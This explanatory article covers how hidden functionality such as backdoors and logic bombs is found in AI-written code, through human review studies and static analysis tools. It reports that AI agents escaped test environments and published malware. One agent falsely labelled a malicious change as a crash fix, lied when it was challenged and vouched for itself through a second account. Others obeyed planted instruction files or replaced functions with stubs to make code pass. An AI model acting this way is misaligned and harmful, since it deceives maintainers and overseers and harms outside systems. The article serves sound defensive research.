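# Detecting hidden functionality in AI-generated code and long documents

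## What is hidden functionality, and what does AI authorship change?

Hidden functionality is behaviour of a program, or an effect of a document, that its description does not disclose and its users would not expect. The description is whatever tells a reader what the text does, such as a manual, a summary, the explanatory note in front of a law, or the commit message for a code change. The problem is older than AI. James Anderson recorded the term "Trojan horse" in 1972 for a program that does something useful while abusing its user's rights, and *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 security flaws, some of them planted. AI systems now write much of the code and many of the documents that people are supposed to check, often at lengths nobody reads with full attention.

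The usual definition for software comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses hosted by the non-profit MITRE. Under its entry *CWE-912*, functionality is hidden when it is missing from both the documentation and the specification, and users and administrators have no obvious interface or command that reaches it. (A specification is a description exact enough to decide whether a given behaviour conforms to it.) In one recorded case, a wireless access point could be configured only through a web page, according to its manual, but it also ran an undisclosed telnet server, a remote login service, from the start.

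Whether functionality is hidden depends on both the text and its description. If a device runs a telnet server that its manual doesn't mention, the server is hidden functionality. If the manual adds a line about it, the server is no longer hidden, even though the code is the same, but it may still be a security problem. A reviewer without any description can only ask whether a behaviour looks suspicious in itself, which is a different and vaguer question.

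MITRE lists two narrower entries under this one. The first, CWE-506 (embedded malicious code), covers code that "appears to be malicious in nature". MITRE warns that a serious attack can fit into one or two lines almost anywhere in an application. The second, *CWE-511* (logic bomb or time bomb), is a subtype of CWE-506 and covers code designed to disrupt a product's legitimate operation once a certain time passes or a logical condition is met. The usual triggers are the system date, a counter or a random number generator.

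### Bugs, Easter eggs and disguised flaws

A program has hidden functionality when it does something extra that its description leaves out, whereas an ordinary bug makes it do its described job badly. Bugs are common in AI-written code, so a deliberately planted one does not stand out. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the same prompts and found bugs in almost half of the resulting snippets. They chose prompts likely to draw out insecure code, and the models are now at least two years old, so the figure doesn't estimate today's rate.

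Some undocumented features are harmless. An Easter egg, such as a game hidden in office software, can still meet MITRE's definition, and so can a hard-coded account a developer left in to make support cheaper. MITRE includes them because any extra function gives an attacker more to exploit. A reviewer who reports an Easter egg has made a correct finding of low importance, and scoring it as a false alarm would be wrong.

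A deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake is harder to classify. Landwehr and colleagues thought that analysts should be able to tell deliberate flaws from mistakes in practice, since hardly anyone writes a Trojan horse by accident. That seems right for one of MITRE's examples, a payment function that also emails each card number to its developer, but wrong for a missing check, where the malicious and careless versions can be identical. In its entry on logic bombs, MITRE also suspects that descriptions of ordinary weaknesses can often fit malicious code, but says that nobody has investigated this closely.

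The text of a program determines what it does but rarely shows why someone wrote it that way, and the word "appears" in CWE-506 reflects this. Landwehr and colleagues had this difficulty with remote debugging features, which programmers add on purpose but which may also let outsiders in. They classified such cases as intentional but non-malicious. Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the change history, the author's messages or, for an AI system, the record of its run. Intent still matters when choosing defenses. Landwehr and colleagues argued that if most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them, whereas against planted flaws it may be more effective to hire trustworthy programmers and spend more on penetration testing, in which testers attack the system.

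### A backdoor in four lines

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, printed a small example that serves well for the rest of the vocabulary. It concerns sudo, a standard Unix tool with which a user runs a command under another account, usually the administrator's. Sudo passes the password that the user types to a checking routine and stores the answer in a variable called `ret`. The imagined attacker adds four lines directly after that step. Two of them are comments that mark the backdoor for the paper's readers, a courtesy no real attacker would extend. The other two do the work:

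```c
if (strcmp(password, "let_me_in") == 0)
{ ret = AUTH_SUCCESS; }
```

The function `strcmp` compares two strings and returns zero when they are identical. If the typed password is `let_me_in`, the program overwrites the true answer with "success". Anyone who knows the phrase can take full control of any machine that runs this version of sudo, while the tool behaves as its manual describes for everyone else. This is a backdoor, meaning hidden functionality that gives undue access to someone who knows the trigger. The trigger is the input, date or condition that sets off the hidden behaviour, here a fixed password. This backdoor is not a logic bomb in MITRE's sense, because it opens access and doesn't disrupt anything.

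The lines above are source code, the form that people write and read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine code that a computer runs. Reviewers of open-source software can usually read the source, but Kokkonis and colleagues point out that reviewers of router firmware often get only the binary, without the development logs that would help them vet it.

Software can look for the backdoor in two broad ways. Static analysis examines the program without running it; a static tool might list every place where a login routine compares its input with a fixed string. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does, but nothing unusual happens until somebody types the right password. With 95 printable characters there are 95⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, possible nine-character passwords, so blind guessing is hopeless. Fuzzing is dynamic analysis with very many automatically generated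 inputs, and modern fuzzers use information from inside the running program to find such fixed strings much faster than random guessing would.

Besides hitting the trigger, the tool needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding that a behaviour is wrong. Many fuzzers look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor does not cause one. Kokkonis and colleagues instead compare the requests that the program makes to the operating system. Every wrong password should lead to an error message, so if sudo starts the requested command after a "wrong" password, that behaviour is worth investigating.

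Three numbers describe how well any such method works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer has 1,000 programs of which 10 contain a backdoor, and that a tool raises 28 alarms, 8 of them correct. Its recall, the share of the hidden items present that it finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of clean programs that it wrongly flags, is 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 8 out of 28, or 29%. Precision depends heavily on how rare backdoors are. With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of programs that contain one,

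precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only one program in 10,000 has a backdoor, about one in 250 alarms from a tool with the same recall and false alarm rate will be correct. Trials that plant backdoors in half the programs can therefore make a tool look far more usable than it would be on real software.

A document can work in much the same way. In an invented service contract, the summary reads "Either party may leave on thirty days' notice," and clause 14 gives each party the right to end the agreement "by thirty days' Notice." But the contract defines "Notice", many pages earlier, as "a written communication that the receiving party has countersigned." A customer who wants to leave therefore needs the supplier's signature, and the supplier can keep the customer by doing nothing. Each provision looks ordinary and binds both sides equally. A reader sees the effect only by applying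 the definition to clause 14, and the trigger is a customer who tries to leave against the supplier's wishes. Unlike a computer, which executes sudo's comparison as written, a court might refuse to read the definition so literally.

### Where it could come from in AI-written text

AI writes a large amount of code, though the figures come mostly from companies with an interest in them. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share includes code that people may have reviewed closely or hardly at all. Google had built internal code models for its staff by 2024, according to Ji and colleagues.

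A hidden function in such code could have at least four origins, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The simplest source of hidden functionality is a person's instruction, and that person need not be the user. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, read instruction files in the folders where they work, and an outsider can supply such a file. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes one that the firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file directed OpenAI's agent Codex to install a malicious package, and in the firm's own tests, mostly with a harmless stand-in, Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Code resisted that attack better, but about half the time it followed a different planted file, which redirected its traffic to an outside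 server. These figures come from a security vendor and cover only what an agent installs or changes on a machine. Agents might also obey a stranger's file when writing software, but the tests did not measure that.

Poisoned training data is a second possible origin. Someone tampers with the examples a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves when a trigger appears. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. An attacker with access to the stored model can also alter it directly, without poisoning the data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons made an agent run an attacker's command when it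 encountered a trigger, such as a change of date. The agent still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, and its researchers found that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the unmodified original. A known, unaltered model is perhaps the closest AI equivalent of the trustworthy programmer whom Landwehr and colleagues wanted to hire.

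Leftover debugging code is quite possibly the most common origin of hidden functionality. Kokkonis and colleagues count a forgotten debug access among unintentional backdoors, and even the sudo lines could come from a tester who was tired of typing a password. Such code is a security risk whoever wrote it. In one of the July incidents described below, an AI agent got into a company's application partly by reading credentials from an exposed debug page. Ji and colleagues counted bugs in AI-written code, so their figure does not show how often models leave debugging shortcuts behind.

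The remaining possibility is that an AI system conceals a function to serve its own aims, for a purpose nobody gave it. The closest documented cases, from the summer of 2026, are not very similar to this.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In one of them Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems,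 including a security firm's malware scanner, from which it took credentials. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, which was false. Anthropic saw "no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It was judging its own product, although it was also arranging an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar a few days later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), citing AISI's technical paper, shows that the proposed change was titled "Fix crash by adding fallback". A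 human maintainer rejected it. AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the exercise. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and some task prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed.

For the maintainer, that change was hidden functionality in the full sense, because it was described as a crash fix but did something else. It was not hidden functionality for AISI, the agent's actual user, which had set a hacking task that the agent pursued by aiming malicious code at outsiders. A hidden function in work that an agent delivers to its own user would act against that user, and neither Anthropic nor AISI reports a case of that. The incidents are good evidence that current models can write such code and describe it falsely, but much weaker evidence about how a model treats its own user. An agent that cannot meet a user's requirements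 might hide a shortcut under the same kind of pressure, but that is an extrapolation.

What the agent did afterwards is also evidence about its intent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that when a GitHub user pointed out the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed that the malicious part had been included by accident. A second account, which the agent also controlled, then vouched for the code. AISI could detect the deception because it had the record of the run, including a summary of the model's reasoning. In that summary, the agent planned to delay the second account's comment so that it would look independent. The maintainer had only the code and what the accounts wrote about it.

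## What do people find when they read the code?

A human maintainer rejected the false crash fix in AISI's incident, but one case does not show how often people succeed. The closest thing to a measurement is Hack-a-Vote, an exercise in a graduate security course at Rice University, with results published in 2004. The instructors had written a simple electronic voting program of about 2,000 lines. For two weeks, each pair of students played a developer bribed to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then had a week to find the security-critical flaws in two versions that other pairs had altered. The instructors did not let anyone compare these versions with the original, because a standard tool would have listed every changed line.

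The students made four broad kinds of alterations to the program. Some falsified votes, some let people vote without a valid PIN or gave them an administrator's powers, some made it possible to work out who had cast which ballot, and some disabled part of the election. Two pairs audited each version. Both pairs found about two-thirds of the alterations, and both missed only one, which disrupted communication between a voting terminal and the console that checks voters' PINs.

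On those figures, the average pair found about five in six of the alterations, made up of the two thirds that both pairs found and half of the remaining third. A second, independent audit therefore helped a good deal, and the overlap between two sets of findings can also help to estimate how many alterations both missed. In a few cases, though, the auditors noticed the altered code but didn't work out what it would do. One such change could drop a candidate from the final tally, and a bug in it may have made it harder to analyse. A reviewer who thinks such code is just badly written might well let it through.

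The instructors thought that their auditors had several advantages over real ones. The students knew the original program, so they could check the altered version against their memory of it. The code was short, clean and well commented, and the rules excluded drastic changes such as rewriting a major subsystem. But the students were not full-time auditors and had only a week for two programs. They also all knew that somebody had tampered with the code, which was probably their largest advantage. The exercise included no clean versions, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

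Real voting software was already much longer. One commercial machine, made by Diebold, had more than 50,000 lines of code. An employee of a company that had reviewed the software said that hiding malicious code in it would be easy, with a 99.9% chance that nobody would notice, but that figure is an untested opinion. People have also caught tampering by means other than reading the code. Around the time of the Rice exercise, Linux developers discovered an attempt to insert malicious code into the kernel, the core of the operating system, because the change had not come through the proper channels.

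Reviewers can also ask questions. The organisers of a review of Pvote, another voting program, inserted a bug and had the reviewers examine the modified version, because they considered insider attacks a major threat that existing systems did not address. According to an organiser's account reproduced in Financial Cryptography (2013), the reviewers received an outline of the program's design principles and could question the organisers as they read, which helped them understand the code quickly. Someone reviewing AI-written code can question the model in much the same way, but its answers are useful only if they are honest. AISI's agent gave a false explanation when a GitHub user challenged it.

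### Telling reviewers what to look for

Most code review is a check for mistakes, style and design, not an audit for sabotage. A developer submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits with a description, and a colleague reads it before the edits join the main program. Two online experiments from the University of Zurich tested how well this kind of reading catches security flaws.

In the first study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' vacations. At least 105 of them had three or more years of professional experience, and the instructions did not mention security. Eighty reviewers saw a version that allowed SQL injection, a well-known flaw with a recognisable pattern, in which text that a user types can become part of a database command.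 The other 66 saw a version that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, to the user's benefit. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 people a 160-line code change that registers users for a web service. It contained two flaws. One wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password into an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break. A control group of 33 got no special instructions. The other 117 learned that the researchers were interested in security, and 76 of them also got a checklist.

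| Planted flaw | Found it with no mention of security | Found it after a security instruction or warning |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% |
| Unchecked negative number (2021) | 21% | 32% |
| Password in the error log (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| Broken password algorithm (2022) | 21% | 62% |

The last column means slightly different things in the two experiments. In 2021 the same people looked twice, so it adds their late finds to their early ones. In 2022 it describes different people, who had the instruction from the start. (The 21% for the negative number is 14 reviewers out of 66; the paper's text gives 18%.)

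The instruction made a large difference in the 2022 study *Less is More*. Reviewers who received it made 127 of 234 possible finds, or 54%, compared with 8 of 66, or 12%, in the control group. The first share is about four and a half times the second. The abstract describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw because it compares odds rather than shares. The only person in the control group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. Others said they had been reading for structure and readability. Three thought finding the weak algorithm was not their job, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment."

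The researchers detected no added benefit from the checklists. One had 22 items, and the other had seven, all relevant to the change. Both pointed to the two flaws, and the software warned participants who left items unanswered. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find one of the flaws, the password in the log, even after the researchers allowed for experience and training.

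Warnings appeared to help less in the 2021 study. Of the 52 people who had missed the negative number, only seven found it after learning that the code contained a vulnerability. Eight of those who never found it said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same change for the vulnerability and stopped looking. SQL injection was much easier to find, although both flaws arise because the program does not check its input. Developers learn to recognise SQL injection from textbooks and jokes, but to find the negative number they had to imagine how a user might abuse the code. A hidden function need not match any textbook pattern, so the negative-number result is probably the better guide to how well reviewers would find one, though this is a guess.

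Braz and colleagues cite similar findings from other research. In an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues (2013), people who reviewed web applications for security were relatively ineffective at spotting SQL injection. In an analysis by di Biase and colleagues of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Reviewers may therefore miss some flaws because they are thinking about other things, which an instruction can partly change.

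### Which flaws get through

Experiments with a 160-line change leave out most of what makes real review hard. Chromium OS, Google's operating system built on Chrome, has more than 41.7 million lines of code and requires code review. Paul, Turzo and Bosu compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one (*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, 2021). To find the first group, they searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words and checked the hits by hand. To find the second, they traced 239 security defects that developers fixed later back to the changes that introduced them.

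The researchers picked the reviews by their outcome, as medical researchers pick patients with and without a disease, so the two totals do not show that Chromium OS reviewers catch 58% of defects. The design does allow a comparison between kinds of defect. In this sample, reviewers had caught all 53 uses of notoriously unsafe functions and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly. But they had caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input, 8 of 66 failures of access control, and none of the 13 cases where a program did not verify that data were authentic.

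Paul and colleagues think that reviewers catch defects they can see in a few lines, and miss those they could recognise only by running the program or understanding much more of the surrounding code. This is plausible, but the search method may have exaggerated the contrast, because the search terms included "race", "deadlock" and the names of several unsafe functions, which relate to the kinds of defect that reviewers appeared to be good at catching. Neither the caught nor the missed group includes defects that nobody has ever found.

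These results are hard to apply to planted code, as the four-line sudo backdoor from the previous section shows. It lets someone in without the right password, so it belongs with the access control failures that reviewers mostly missed. But a reader can see what it does from a single comparison with a fixed phrase, and Paul and colleagues found that people were good at catching defects of that sort. A backdoor created by leaving out a check elsewhere in the program would be harder to see.

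The study also found that reviewers were less likely to catch a defect the more directories a change touched, and more likely to catch it if the review took longer or if they had often reviewed the same file before. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall tended to catch fewer defects. Paul and colleagues suggest that fatigue or haste may be a reason, and that finding security defects may take a skill that ordinary reviewing does not teach.

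In the Chromium OS study, the odds of catching a security defect were 4.55 times higher in changes that fixed a bug than in other changes. If that held elsewhere, a false label such as "Fix crash" might bring a change more scrutiny, although the Chromium OS labels were presumably honest. The number of reviewers made no detectable difference, whereas at Rice a second pair of auditors found much that the first had missed. The most likely explanation is that the Rice pairs worked separately, while colleagues on a project see each other's comments and may each rely on the other to have read carefully.

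The Zurich and Chromium OS studies looked at mistakes. Hidden functions may be harder to find, because whoever writes them is trying to get them past the reviewer. The Rice auditors did much better than the Zurich reviewers, but they had a week, a small program they already knew, and the certainty that there was something to find. Without a trial that hides functions in ordinary changes and tells the reviewers nothing, we can't tell how well reviewers would do without those advantages. The closest measured conditions are those of the Zurich control groups, whose detection rate was no more than about a fifth for three of the four flaws.

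### How much of the code people still read

All of these results assume that somebody reads the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

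The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code to read rose even more than the number of pull requests.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without any comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer still wrote comments on only about three reviews a month while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled, although such an approval could follow a careful reading. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

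Each developer made more reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, than before. But reverts grew more slowly than the company's pull requests as a whole, so their share did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts are a coarse measure. Reverts are even weaker evidence about hidden functions, because developers revert a change when they notice a problem, and a backdoor causes no noticeable problem if nobody has used its trigger. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' use of the tools, so it may be ahead of most others.

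The evidence from public projects is less consistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GitHub, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed was over 50% in mid-2025. By early 2026 it had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14%. But in 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work is independently reviewed more or less often than human work depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Either choice is reasonable when the aim is to find hidden functionality. The developer did not write the code and can inspect it more independently than its writer could, but also asked for it and may be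 inclined to accept something that appears to work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests in AI developers' own open-source projects were formally reviewed by someone other than the author. Across 224 organisations, the review rate for pull requests with traceable AI involvement was typically about 8 percentage points below the 80% rate for other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by individual contributor. The rate was much lower for "fleet operators", apparently the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, and fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

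AI can also influence which changes get a reviewer's attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. If the AI summarises a change misleadingly or ranks it low, a reviewer who would have recognised the hidden function may never look at that change.

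### What it would take to read everything

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, shows how large a single AI-written change can be. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 automated workflows of Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the pull request for the new version added more than a million. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

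Hack-a-Vote gives a reading pace whose results are known. Each pair had a week for two programs of about 2,000 lines, or 4,000 lines in total. At that pace one pair would need 250 weeks, nearly five years, to read a million lines. The students worked part-time, so the number of hours is unknown, but the calculation is simple:

hours of reading = lines of code / lines read per hour.

At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need 5,000 hours to read a million lines. Finishing in the 11 days that the port took would require about 57 people reading for eight hours every day. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, which hardly leaves time to think about what the code does, one reader would need 1,000 hours, about half a working year. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take six and a half hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Even a full reading would not find everything.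 In the 2022 Zurich experiment, people who knew to look for security flaws missed nearly half of those in 160 lines of code.

Sumner did not try to read all the code. Two separate instances of Claude reviewed every line, and he relied on a test suite with a million assertions (automatic checks of what the program does) that the team already used for the old version. He also watched the workflows and read their output for problems. Unlike new software, the port had an old program that served as a very detailed description of what it should do, and a reviewer could compare the two file by file.

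This partial reading showed that when Sumner asked Claude to make all the parts of the program compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, placeholders that do not do the function's work. It also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that the behaviour stopped within hours.

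Reading a sample is much better for finding a habit like this than for finding a single planted function. Suppose someone reads a random 5% of the files and recognises every problem in them. If a bad habit affects 100 files, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The chance of seeing a backdoor in a single file is 5%.

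## What does static analysis find?

Static analysis software can check every file in a program, while a person reading a million lines has to rely on samples. In one recent experiment, the scanners Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds to check 1,355 Python files. But what a scanner finds depends on its rules. Most rules describe known kinds of mistakes, so a scanner can miss a hidden function that contains none.

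### From code to alarm

An analyser first parses the code. It splits the text into names, operators and punctuation and arranges them in a tree, which records, for example, which comparison is the condition of an `if` and which assignment is its body. The analyser can check simple rules, such as a ban on calling a function known to be unsafe, using only this tree.

Next, the analyser builds a control-flow graph for each function. The nodes are blocks of instructions that always run together, and the edges are the jumps that execution can take from one block to another. With the backdoor in place, sudo's password routine has three blocks:

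```
A: ret = answer of the normal password check
   is the password "let_me_in"?   yes -> B,  no -> C
B: ret = AUTH_SUCCESS             then -> C
C: return ret
```

The program can reach B only if the comparison in A succeeds, so the comparison guards B. It does not guard C, which the program reaches either way. Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Difuzer*, define the statements that a condition *c* guards on its "yes" side as

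*T* = { *s* : every path to *s* passes through *c*, and *s* runs if and only if *c* is true }.

For the comparison with `let_me_in`, this set contains one statement, the assignment in B.

The analyser uses taint analysis to find SQL injection. It marks every value that comes from a chosen source, such as a web form, and every value computed from a marked one. If a marked value reaches a chosen sink, meaning a sensitive operation such as a database command, the analyser reports a match with a rule.

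In sudo, the source is the typed password. The mark spreads to the normal checking routine and to `strcmp`, neither of which is a dangerous place for a password. The harmful value, `AUTH_SUCCESS`, is a constant. Only the `if` connects it to the password, and it isn't computed from the password, so the mark never reaches it. The added lines are correct C, so rules against SQL injection, memory errors or unsafe functions don't flag them.

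Static analysis needs a rule written for the purpose to catch them. Veracode's *Detecting Certified Pre owned Software and Devices* (2009), a slide deck from a software security company, suggests listing all the fixed strings in a program and focusing on those it uses in comparisons. That would find `let_me_in`, but it would also find every option name that sudo compares with what the user typed, and somebody would have to go through the list.

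A general static analysis rule needs a pattern that is wrong in almost any program, such as unchecked text in a database command. Opening a network port, sending an email and comparing two strings don't qualify. The undocumented telnet server and the payment function that emails card numbers both use ordinary operations correctly, and only their purpose is wrong. Veracode's *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (2007) already listed undocumented commands and leftover debugging code as things to look for. It gives the example of a 1994 version of the chat program ircII, in which two hidden commands, JUPE and GROK, gave access to the account running the program. An analyser can't distinguish such commands from the program's other commands unless it also has the documentation to compare them with.

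### Tools built for hidden functions

Researchers have therefore built tools that look for signs of concealment instead of mistakes. The best-known tools are from 2015 to 2021, so their results are dated. Newer work on the same problems mostly runs the program or has an AI model read it.

Stringer looks for fixed values that decide which code runs. Thomas, Chothia and Garcia (2017), in *Stringer*, designed it for the binaries in routers, cameras and similar devices. It first works out which functions compare strings, since manufacturers often strip the names from a binary. It then records, for each block, which strings the input must match for the program to get there. Each block adds to the score of such a string by

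*n* × ln(1 + *q*/*d*),

where *n* is the number of instructions in the block, *q* is the share of the recorded routes to the block that require the string, and *d* is the number of edges leading into the block. A string that alone opens a large part of a function gets a high score.

In the sudo example, *q* and *d* are both 1 for block B, so each instruction adds ln 2, or about 0.69. B is a single assignment, so `let_me_in` would score only a few points. In the tested firmware, ordinary file server commands scored between 8 and 16, and the word `admin` in one backdoored login routine scored 171. Stringer would probably rank the sudo backdoor far down its list, because it counts only code within the same function and the backdoor's serious consequences happen elsewhere in the program.

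Thomas and colleagues ran Stringer on 2,451,532 binaries from 7,590 firmware images, taking an average of 1.31 seconds per binary. They found three login backdoors, two of them previously unknown. In a video recorder, Stringer ranked the function containing the backdoor third out of 15,669, which greatly reduced the amount of code to read. But they found the suspicious binaries by searching Stringer's reports for words such as `admin` and `root`, and they confirmed each backdoor by hand. They knew of too few real backdoors to calculate a false alarm rate. Kokkonis and colleagues, whose own tool tests programs by running them, later found that Stringer detected 4 of the 17 backdoors in their test set.

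*HumIDIFy* (Thomas, Garcia and Chothia, 2017) compares a firmware binary with what programs of its type normally do. A trained classifier first identifies which service the binary provides, such as a web server or a telnet server. Static analysis then checks the binary against a manually written profile of what that service should do. The profile describes, for example, web servers in general rather than the product under review.

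HumIDIFy's classifier identified 96.45% of binaries correctly. In 50 randomly chosen firmware images, HumIDIFy flagged nine binaries, one of which contained a known backdoor in Tenda routers. It also found backdoors the researchers had put into a web server and a telnet server, regardless of the processor or compiler settings they used. They did not expect it to find login bypasses or highly complex backdoors. It would probably also miss the access point's undisclosed telnet server, because that server may do only what telnet servers normally do.

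*Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) looks for ways past authentication and is the tool best suited to the sudo backdoor. An analyst first states which operations should require a login. The tool then uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that each path through the program places on it, and solves them. It reports a path if an attacker could work out the required input, a test that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call input determinism.

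Sudo normally checks the password against a record stored on the machine, which the code does not contain. The backdoor path instead accepts `let_me_in`, which is written in the condition that checks for it. Firmalice's test identifies this path as a backdoor if the analyst has listed running a command as another user among the protected operations, however few instructions the condition guards.

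*Firmalice* reports results for three commercial devices. The tool found backdoors in two and determined that an attacker would need an ordinary user's credentials to use the backdoor in the third. The method can work, but three devices are too few to show how often it does. The tool was also slow, taking 12 to 705 minutes per example, according to the Stringer paper.

A more basic problem is recognising which code performs the login. *Through the Authentication Maze* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with two login systems. A request that mixed the two got in because each system left the check to the other. Firmalice can recognise one system by the message "login success", but the other has no such text. The paper's own tool, AuthSpark, runs the firmware and compares successful logins with failed ones to find where they diverge. On firmware from 32 devices, it detected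 all 14 known flaws and found six new ones in the latest versions.

### Suspicious conditions in Android apps

TriggerScope and Difuzer search Android apps for logic bombs by looking for suspicious conditions that guard sensitive operations. TriggerScope considers only conditions that depend on the time, the phone's location or text messages. Samhi and colleagues built Difuzer to cover more conditions. They compiled a list of 1,285 methods through which an app can learn about its surroundings, including the phone's contacts, network and sensors, and they use taint analysis to see which conditions depend on the results.

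Difuzer then describes each of these conditions with nine numbers. They include how many sensitive operations the condition guards, whether the guarded code starts background tasks, and how differently the app behaves when the condition is true and when it is false. A model trained on 10,000 conditions from apps that no antivirus program had flagged picks out the unusual conditions.

Samhi and colleagues ran Difuzer on 10,000 apps from 2020 that at least five antivirus programs had flagged. With library code excluded, taint analysis found an average of 14.6 candidate conditions per app, and the model reduced this to 0.24. Difuzer reported 259 apps. The researchers checked 102 of them by hand and found a suspicious hidden operation in 101, which gives the 99% precision in the paper's abstract. But only 30 of the 102 contained a logic bomb, so the precision for logic bombs was about 29%.

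This work treats code as hidden if it runs only under a certain condition, whether or not the app's description mentions it. Samhi and colleagues point out that reading the phone's location is normal for a navigation app and suspicious for a calculator, but none of the nine numbers depends on what an app claims to do. This may be one reason Difuzer flagged 3.54% of apps the researchers considered benign, about the same as the 3.39% of malicious apps it flagged when it included library code. One of the benign apps checked the phone's processor type and then copied a matching program file, which was unusual but harmless.

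The researchers could not obtain TriggerScope, so they rebuilt it from its published description. Of 102 apps in which their version reported a logic bomb, 97 were false alarms. Nearly all its reports on the full set concerned time, and apps have many harmless reasons to check the time. Difuzer found seven logic bombs in the same 102 apps, including only two of the five that TriggerScope had correctly identified. It missed the other three because its list of methods did not cover them. The paper concludes that Difuzer misses fewer logic bombs than TriggerScope. This is probably right, since TriggerScope found only 2 of the 30 in the other sample, but finding two out of five suggests that Difuzer also missed many.

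### Vulnerable code with a clean scan

A clean scan doesn't rule out even ordinary flaws. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three collections of security-related code, some of it written by language models. At least one scanner flagged 701 files, and neither flagged the other 654. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano read those 654 files and proposed 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 of them. A second agent, using the same model, tried to exploit each proposed vulnerability in an isolated environment.

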